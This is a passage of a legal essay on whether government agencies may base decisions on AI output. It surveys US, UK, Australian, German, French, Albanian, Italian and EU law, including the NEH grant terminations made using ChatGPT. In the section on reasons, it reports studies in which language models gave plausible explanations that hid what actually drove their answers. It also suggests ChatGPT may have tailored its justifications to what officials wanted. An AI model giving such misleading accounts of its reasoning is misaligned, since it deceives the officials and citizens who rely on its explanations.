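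The Supreme Court held that this, if true, would be unlawful. In Chief Justice Hughes's words, "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony in Wallace's absence, and staff could sift and analyse it, as long as Wallace himself considered the evidence before deciding. An AI could presumably do the sifting.

The case went back for trial, and Wallace testified that he had dipped into a transcript of about 10,000 pages. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Court set his order aside because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case, but it declined to examine how much of the evidence he had read. In 1941, in a later round of the litigation, it said that nobody should have questioned Wallace about his thinking. Courts now presume that officials have done their job properly, and they generally require strong evidence of bad faith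 before an official has to testify about how she decided.

*Morgan* forbids officials to approve decisions without reading them, but it makes violations very hard to prove. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a federal appeals court would not investigate whether a new commissioner, about two weeks into the job, had really considered the complicated vitamin regulations he issued. *Morgan* also may not apply to the university's case, because it concerned a decision that by law required a hearing, and a grant cancellation may not require one. The university's best evidence might be a computer log showing that the agency head approved each cancellation in four seconds, but the presumption that officials act properly makes such a log difficult to obtain.

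### The argument over automated agencies

Coglianese and Lai conclude that existing American doctrine contains no inherent barrier to AI, even when it replaces human judgment entirely. They argue largely by comparing AI with human officials. They cite research showing that the outcome of a disability claim depends heavily on which official handles it, and a study estimating that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. If human officials tire, forget and favour some groups over others, a legal rule requiring human decisions would protect the public less than it seems to.

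Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that Congress gives agencies broad powers, and courts tolerate this, because agencies are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to individual cases. An agency that buys a system its own staff do not understand weakens its claim to both expertise and flexibility. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger add that software contains policy choices, such as how many eligible people a benefits system may refuse to stop one fraudulent claim. An agency may make such a choice when it buys the software, without any official having considered it.

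The disagreement arises partly because Coglianese and Lai defend well-tested systems that agencies supervise responsibly, while Calo and Citron describe the systems agencies have often bought. Coglianese's position fits current doctrine better, since courts have not turned the critics' point about expertise into a general ban. But his conclusion depends on agencies using the systems responsibly, and the doctrines on delegation give judges few ways to check that they do. Judges mostly check this through the separate duty to give adequate reasons.

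### Ministers and their civil servants

British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", who could not make every decision personally. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) explains why officials may lawfully decide instead. During the war an official in the Ministry of Works requisitioned a food factory, and its owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that the official's decision was constitutionally the minister's own. Under this *Carltona* principle, the official does not count as the minister's delegate.

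Lord Greene justified the principle by pointing out that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. If a minister gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently, Parliament could hold the minister to account.

It is unclear whether the *Carltona* principle covers software. A minister can answer to Parliament for a bad computer system as well as for a bad official, and the practical need to delegate is the same. But Lord Greene was describing people who work under a minister's authority and can exercise judgment on the minister's behalf. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 also provides that a computer may make certain benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an official is responsible for its operation, which suggests that Parliament thought *Carltona* did not already cover computers.

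A department can avoid the uncertainty by having an official approve each output. Under *Carltona*, the official's decision then counts as the minister's, but the official must actually make a decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister had no objection, and he applied it without considering anything else. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide. An official whose policy was always to follow an AI would be open to the same challenge, which would be much easier to prove if the policy were written down than if it were only a habit.

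Some statutes require a minister to consider a decision personally, and ignoring this can invalidate both the decision and any conviction that depends on it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the 1975 convictions of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from prison. A more junior minister had signed the order detaining him, but the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. His detention was therefore unlawful, and he could not be guilty of trying to escape from it.

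### A letter that nobody had read

Australia has the most direct ruling on whether a decision needs a human mind. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

After speaking to both men, Celantano thought he had agreed only that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system then produced and sent a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, which Celantano had not read. It stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter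 in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 and could not use it again, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. He lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle everything, but they held that a decision to cancel interest required "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he did not think he had the authority to cancel that much, though he did.

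Justice Kerr dissented because Celantano had the authority to decide, deciding was his job, and nothing about the letter would have warned Pintarich of a mistake. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received a wrongly typed version and signed it without checking, the result would have been a decision, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might be becoming "an artefact of the past", since government computers already made decisions in bulk. He noted that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. Kerr doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare.

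On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Its commentator found the debate about what counts as a decision "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system.

The majority's test resembles the reasoning in *Turner v Turner*, the English case that protected beneficiaries whose trustees had signed deeds without reading them, but in *Pintarich* the test helped the careless agency. It is usually hard to prove that an official approved something unread, because officials rarely volunteer it. Here the tax office wanted to avoid being bound by the letter, so its own officer gave the evidence. Kerr's approach seems fairer to people who have to rely on what the government sends them.

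The ruling may not apply to every official who approves something without reading it. Celantano didn't know that the letter dealt with interest. An official who knowingly approves 600 AI recommendations without opening them has at least concluded that she will follow the AI, and a court could find that mental process sufficient. She might then have made a decision, though a bad one that a court could set aside for other reasons. If no human was involved at all, there would seem to be no decision under the majority's test, unless a statute provided otherwise.

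### Statutes that treat the computer's decision as the official's

Many Australian statutes do provide otherwise. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law then treats them as that official's decisions. Lawyers call these *deeming* provisions. The Migration Act has one too, and it also lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program malfunctions, a protection Pintarich did not have.

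A deeming provision removes the need for a mental process and gives the person affected a decision to challenge, but it doesn't make that decision correct. Australia's social security statute already had a deeming provision when the government ran its Robodebt scheme between 2015 and 2019. The scheme used software to spread people's annual income evenly across the year and demand repayment of benefits from anyone who then seemed to have received too much. It wrongly raised about A$1.7 billion of debts against more than 400,000 people. The scheme was unlawful because average income did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

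A royal commission on Robodebt recommended in July 2023 that Australia reform the law on automated decisions and create a body to monitor them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted from November 2024 to January 2025 on a general framework that could include safeguards before, during and after a decision. The framework was still a proposal when the consultation closed, so an agency's powers depended on whether its own statute mentioned computers. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computers make, or substantially help to make, using personal information.

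Deeming provisions were a modest step when programs applied fixed rules, such as checking whether someone had already registered a business name. Most of them do not distinguish such programs from an AI that weighs evidence. A provision drafted for fixed-rule programs could therefore also cover the AI, though Parliament might never have considered whether it should.

### Germany and France draw a line

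In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. *Discretion* here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the owner of an illegally built shed to demolish it. A *margin of assessment* is room to judge whether a condition is met, such as whether a candidate's exam answer was good enough.

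Income tax is a typical candidate for automation because the statute fixes the amount once the facts are known. The tax code allows software to issue an assessment unless something about the case calls for an official. The authority must also consider important facts that the taxpayer provides and the automated process would miss. If software alone made a discretionary decision, the person affected could ask a court to annul it.

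Section 35a is less strict than it looks. More specific legislation can displace it, and the parallel provision on social benefits does not mention discretion. It also applies only to *fully* automated decisions, so it does not apply if an official approves an AI's recommendation to demolish the shed, even with a single click. But German courts annul a discretionary decision when the official failed to exercise discretion. The homeowner could win by showing that the official never considered letting the shed stay, although an AI could easily write a paragraph saying that the official did.

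France allows more automation but is stricter about the kind of software. In 2018 Parliament widened the government's power to base decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm, using an exception in GDPR Article 22. Senators challenged the change before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, arguing that officials would give up their power to algorithms that made their own rules. On 12 June 2018 the Council upheld the statute on the understanding that the authority would set the rules and criteria in advance.

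It added that the authority has to understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. The person can also appeal to the authority, which cannot rely on the algorithm alone when deciding the appeal.

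The ban on self-revising algorithms may cover fewer systems than the Council expected. A language model's training usually ends before an agency starts using it, so the model does not literally revise its own rules. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle to using such a model. An authority can describe the instructions it gave the model, but it would struggle to show in detail how they produced a particular refusal.

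### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella was already a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella was not among the 16 ministers whom President Bajram Begaj appointed on 15 September, and that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

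The president's decrees were more legally cautious than the announcement. The Albanian Government's list of ministers records that Rama, as prime minister, "also assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, so Diella gained a title but not this responsibility. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reported that the president's office had explained, before he named the other ministers, that the decree gave the prime minister a specific function.

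Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025. They argued that the president had created a new ministry, and given Rama a responsibility, without any basis in the constitution or statute. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), gives a separate reason for each of the powers that might have let it hear the case:

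- It can review general rules, but the decrees affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the 39 members were not a party to one.
- It can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program and a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity. The rules on who can be a minister therefore did not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

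The decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). The government won on the ground that Diella, its AI minister, is not actually a minister. The court also said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. A company that lost a tender could cite that statement if it discovered that Diella had chosen the winner. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund took a bigger legal risk by giving SKAI an actual board seat and vote.

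In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot". ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, a year after Diella was announced, prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed it.

The Albanian government still plans a larger role for Diella. On 17 November 2026 Albania's public broadcaster reported that "Minister Diella" had presented a new model of centralised procurement (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama said at the presentation that work on the new electronic system was about to begin and that humans would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement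 in the autumn of next year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). Under Rama's plan, Diella will oversee how officials write the technical specifications, calculate the maximum price and evaluate the bids, and a human will then award the contract.

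## Do rules on reasons stop an agency from adopting a machine's answer?

American law stops a federal agency from adopting a machine's answer that it cannot defend in writing, but does much less to stop the agency if it can, because judges review the written explanation and seldom ask how the agency reached its decision. That used to be a reasonable compromise, since somebody generally had to think about a decision to justify it at length. A language model can now write the justification in seconds, even if nobody has thought about the decision.

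### What an agency has to explain

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, after a change of president, it repealed the order because most carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court set the repeal aside, reasoning that if detachable belts were ineffective, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

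Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignores an important part of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a mere difference of opinion.

None of these tests depends on who did the reasoning, and an AI system and a civil servant can each fail any of them.

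The agency must also defend its decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on court decisions about fiduciaries, which the Supreme Court thought the Commission had misread. The Commission's lawyers defended the order on other grounds, but the Court would consider only the grounds on which the Commission itself had acted. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result with better reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

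*Chenery* makes it risky for an agency to adopt an AI's answer and leave the explanation to its lawyers. But *Chenery II* suggests that defeating the agency in court may achieve little, because the agency can make the same decision again with better reasons. A university that won back its research grant in court could receive a second cancellation letter a month later, with reasons that a model had written in a minute.

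To make a regulation, an agency must normally also publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Courts expect the agency to answer every significant objection. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one such objection properly. An AI that can read 50,000 comments could help an agency avoid that mistake, but it could also miss an important one.

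### What judges do not ask

Judges seldom look behind an agency's explanation, partly because of *Morgan IV*, the 1941 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned about his thinking. The Court compared him to a judge, who may not be questioned about how he reached a judgment.

Under the *presumption of regularity*, judges presume that officials have done their job properly. They also assume that the agency has handed over the complete *administrative record*, meaning the documents it considered, unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

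Officials who give no reasons for a decision have less protection from being questioned about it in court. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without making formal findings. The Supreme Court said that judges could require officials to testify in such a case. If the Secretary had made formal findings at the time, a court would have needed strong evidence of bad faith before requiring testimony. A page of reasons can therefore help the official who signed it avoid testifying, as well as justify the decision. An agency head who signs 600 cancellations, each with a machine-written page of reasons attached, may get both benefits without reading any of the pages.

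The main exception is for *pretext*, where the stated reason is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted the census to ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Documents showed that he had wanted the question almost from his first days in office, and that his own staff had prompted the Justice Department to ask for it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support his choice, but sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the explanation was "contrived". The government then dropped the question.

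This is the closest the Supreme Court has come to requiring that an agency's reasons be genuine. But the Court stressed that the case was unusual and that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. The challengers also had thousands of pages of internal documents, which most people with a complaint against an agency never see.

### The humanities grants

The most detailed account of officials adopting a machine's answers comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives. The federal trial judge in New York, McMahon (2026), held on 7 May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful.

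President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH's staff had rated its grants by their connection to DEI. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up to cut spending, then looked for more grants to end. One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that the staff had not linked to DEI, pasted a short description of each into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

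ChatGPT answered yes for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, a whaling museum, and a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for termination. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know the answers came from ChatGPT. He asked the two DOGE staffers to spare some grants, but they refused. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's name at the bottom of the termination letters. One version of the letter cited a change in the agency's priorities, among other standard reasons, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

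The government's first version of the administrative record did not mention ChatGPT either. None of its 27 documents showed how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then added about 3,700 documents, including the first ones on ChatGPT. A judge who had accepted the original 27 would not have known that an AI was involved.

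She ruled against the government on three grounds. It had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing grant holders for views it associated with DEI and for a perceived link with the previous administration. It had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects for their connection with race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. DOGE also had no legal power to end the grants, so she considered McDonald's name on the letters only "a fig leaf".

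None of this requires a human to decide. Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words from his own list, such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay", and the judge treated that as discrimination too. If the two men had carefully read every application and ended the same grants for the same reasons, the government would still have lost.

Some plaintiffs also argued that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon did not decide this. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 suggest that such challenges to cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money for broken contracts. A university whose grant was cancelled on a model's recommendation might therefore be unable to use *State Farm*. It would need to show a constitutional violation, as these plaintiffs did, or show that someone without legal power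 made the decision.

The order requires the government to withdraw the termination letters and bars it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. It does not require immediate payment, and NEH can still end a grant for a lawful reason. As a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other judges, and the government had 60 days to appeal.

### "It was ChatGPT"

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon disagreed, writing that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes." She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he read ChatGPT's explanation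 and disagreed with it.

This reasoning prevents officials from blaming the software, but it also helps an agency that wants to automate. If the AI's answer is the government's own, an agency head who adopts it can say that she made the decision and that nobody took her power away. McDonald's signature was a formality because DOGE had overruled him, and the judge did not treat ChatGPT as a rival decision-maker. If McDonald had typed the question himself and freely adopted the answers, the objection about DOGE's powers would have disappeared, although the constitutional objections would have remained.

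Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that plans to outsource regulatory decisions to language models "will not work", but the case did not go that far. Ascher is more persuasive in pointing out that officials very rarely write down a discriminatory question and file the answers in a spreadsheet. A more careful agency could ask which grants best served its current priorities. The model might choose many of the same grants, and the spreadsheet would look much less incriminating.

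### Plans to write and repeal rules with AI

DOGE also proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis describe the proposal, which the Washington Post obtained in summer 2025, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. DOGE expected to save 93% of the labour by automating research, drafting and the analysis of public comments.

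The proposal allowed 12 minutes for a human to review each AI-generated plan for a repeal, and a hundredth of a second of review for each public comment. At that rate, 100,000 comments would take about 17 minutes. *State Farm* was about a repeal, so an agency needs reasons to abolish a rule as well as to make one. The expected surge in repeals had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

Other plans leave more work to people or are less specific about how much people would do. Officials at the Department of Transportation reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to sort public comments, with human supervision throughout. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

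A fast first draft is not legally suspect in itself. If a model drafts a rule on truck brakes in 30 seconds and engineers then spend six months testing and rewriting it, the agency has only saved some drafting time. The legal difficulty begins when the engineers have only 12 minutes to test and rewrite the draft.

### Does the law require a human to think?

Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement in making rules. They offer several arguments, some much easier to enforce than others.

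Language models invent facts, agree with mistaken users, repeat biases from their training data and can lose track of long documents. These errors closely match the faults listed in *State Farm*. A model that overlooks a study in the record has ignored part of the problem, and one that invents a study has contradicted the evidence. This argument shows that careless use of AI is risky, but it would not apply to a model that made no errors, and the risk should shrink as models improve.

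A stronger argument is that an agency must justify its method. Courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain the models' assumptions and defend them against criticism. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. They cite a federal appeals court's statement that responsibility for a policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

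They also argue that an agency must deliberate. The Act allows a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented", and they think Congress expected agencies to actually reason through policy problems. In their view, an official who approves a model's choice after 12 minutes has abdicated this duty and risks a finding that the reasons are contrived. They add that a court has warned agency heads against relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments, and that a model's summaries could be skewed in the same way.

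Their last argument is that officials must not have closed minds. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", though they know of no case in which anyone has met this standard. An AI might meet it, because an agency could instruct the AI never to question the policy it is defending.

The opposing view is that an explanation is enough if it fits the evidence in the record and answers the comments, whether a civil servant, a consultant or a machine wrote it. Under *Chenery*, judges review the agency's stated grounds, and *Morgan IV* discourages them from looking behind those grounds. Agency heads have long signed rules they did not write and may not have read in full. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to impose rulemaking procedures beyond those the law requires, and the Act does not mention human review.

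Ascher and Lewis could reply that they are interpreting the Act's own words. Congress can hardly have had software in mind when it required "consideration" in 1946. The reading is fair, but a judge who accepted it would still need evidence that nobody had considered the matter, and the usual rules make that evidence hard to get.

| What the agency must do | Can a judge check it without questioning officials? |
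|---|---|
| Avoid errors and omissions | Yes, by comparing the explanation with the evidence |
| Justify its use of the model | Yes, if the record shows that it used one |
| Deliberate | Seldom |
| Consider public comments | Partly, by reading the agency's answers |
| Keep an open mind | Almost never |

The record-only view more accurately describes what judges usually do. The argument about method is the most promising for challengers because it fits that practice. Under it, the agency would have to put more in the record, but the judge would not have to study anyone's thoughts.

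The effect of these rules depends on whether the model's work belongs in the record. Under the broad definition applied in McMahon, the record covers everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", which would seem to include a prompt and its output. But a federal appeals court held in 2019 that papers recording an agency's internal deliberations are not part of the record. An agency would probably compare a model's draft to a junior lawyer's memo, which it could normally withhold, while a challenger would compare it to the output of an economic model, which the agency has to disclose and defend. Both comparisons are reasonable when the same system has analysed the data, chosen the policy and written the memo.

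Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave for later how much it applies to less extreme uses. The harder cases will probably come from those uses, such as when an official spends three hours on a 400-page rule, reads the summary closely and makes a few changes.

### Reasons on demand

Before language models became common, lawyers worried that machines could not explain their answers. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, the law professor Bernard Bell (2021) gave the example of an algorithm that predicts which shoes people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast. The prediction might be accurate, but nobody could give a sensible reason for it. Bell expected this to limit agencies' most ambitious uses of AI, at least for a time, because administrative law requires some intelligible connection between a rule and its purpose.

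A language model can readily give an intelligible reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) compares this with pretext, where the stated reason can also differ from the actual one. But an official who gives a false reason usually knows it is false, while an agency that passes on a model's false reason may sincerely believe it. A legal test designed to detect contrived explanations may therefore miss an honest mistake about why the model answered as it did.

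Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both studies tested models that are now old, but an agency would need evidence that its own model was different before it treated the model's explanation as a true account.

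In the NEH case, McMahon thought ChatGPT might similarly have inferred that the men wanted grounds for ending grants, and produced explanations to satisfy them. That could explain why it linked a restored Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI. She could see that something was wrong because the explanations were so poor. A better model, asked to justify ending the same grant, might have cited duplicated funding or limited public access, and a judge would have had little reason to doubt it.

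Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. The Regulatory Review notes that courts deal with this by checking whether an agency followed proper procedures, as a rough substitute for knowing what anyone thought. The essay argues that this substitute probably will not work for AI, because agency staff swear an oath and the law protects those who report misconduct, while software has no comparable incentive to be candid. The argument about staff is persuasive, since any of the 20 people who might work on a rule may object in an email or talk to a journalist. In the NEH case, some of the best evidence came from employees who told grant holders that DOGE had made the decision. An agency that automated the work would have fewer such witnesses.

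An agency can test an AI model in ways that it could never test an official, so the essay goes too far when it claims that an agency cannot know whether its AI relied on improper factors. Nobody can tell from a model's explanation why it gave an answer. But the agency could run the description of the Chinese American veterans' project 100 times, then remove the words "Chinese American" and run it 100 times more. If the answers changed from yes to no, the model was responding to ethnicity, whatever explanation it gave. A challenger could run the same test if the agency had kept the prompt and the supplier still offered that version of the model. Requiring both to be preserved would probably expose false reasons more effectively than requiring longer statements of reasons.

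### Italy's teachers

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, has developed rules on the algorithm as well as the reasons for a decision. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted. The ministry could not explain why.

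In 2018 an administrative court in Rome took a strict view, holding that an algorithm could never replace the judgment of a human official. The Council of State was more welcoming. In April 2019 it accepted that software can make public administration faster and more impartial, but it found for the teachers because nobody could tell how the system had reached its results. In a group of rulings that December, it set out three principles:

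- People must be able to find out that an algorithm was involved and how it works.
- The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so a human must be able to check it, confirm it or overrule it.
- The authority must prevent the algorithm from discriminating.

The court took much of this from European data protection law. It also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, a more permissive position than Germany's general rule. Italy's 2023 code on public contracts applies the same principles to automated procurement.

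The Italian approach would have exposed DOGE's use of ChatGPT much sooner, because grant holders would have been entitled to know about it. It is less clear whether the approach would have required anyone to read the answers. A human who can overrule the machine may never do so, and the 2019 rulings do not specify how much checking is enough.

The first principle is probably the harder one for a language model to satisfy. The court expected an authority to disclose who designed the algorithm, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and which data it used. The ministry could have disclosed this for software that sorted teachers by rank and preference. If it used a language model, the ministry could send every teacher a fluent letter explaining the posting, but an Italian judge would still want to know how the system had actually chosen that posting.

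## What does GDPR Article 22 forbid?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids companies and public authorities from leaving an important decision about a person entirely to software, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It applies only to decisions about individual people, so a European company could let an AI choose its strategy, budget and acquisitions without breaching the article.

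Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French statute of January 1978 that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the GDPR replaced that directive in May 2018.

### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

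A legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, as when a benefits office refuses a claim. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the GDPR, gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that targeted advertising would usually not qualify, although repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to people in financial trouble might. The effect does not have to be bad, so the automatic approval of a loan is also a decision with legal effects.

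The word "solely" causes the most disputes. The article still covers a decision that a human approves only as a formality, and regulators look at whether the reviewer could in practice have changed the outcome.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the article was a ban or only a right that people had to claim. If it were only a right, a bank could automate all its refusals and have a human review only the few that applicants contested. If it were a ban, the bank would break the law with its first unauthorised automated refusal, even if the applicant never learned that software was responsible. The data protection authorities read the article as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023.

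### When a credit score is the decision

That ruling, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), concerned Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the bureau to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders.

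If SCHUFA was right that it had not made the decision, applicants would have struggled to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, and the lender could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

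The court's approach is more realistic about how lending works than a strict reading of "solely" would be. If lenders refuse nearly everyone with a low score, a loan officer who considers the application afterwards has little left to decide. The objection is that the legislature wrote "solely", not "mainly", yet under this approach a score can be an automated decision even when a loan officer considers the application after it arrives.

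The ruling could also affect companies that sell AI tools. Suppose a supplier scores job applicants, and employers reject almost everyone who scores below 60. The supplier may be making Article 22 decisions about thousands of people it has never dealt with, even if its contract says that the employer always makes the final decision. The court did not specify how often a customer must follow a score before the customer "draws strongly" on it, so a supplier whose customers follow its scores 70% of the time can't be sure whether Article 22 applies to it.

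### How much the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check indicated that she might not pay. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that conclusion.

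The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could say that she would have passed if she had paid two particular bills on time.

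A language model can easily produce such a sentence, but the court's word "actually" means the sentence must accurately describe how the agency treated her data. The agency could check this by changing the two bills in her file and rerunning the model.

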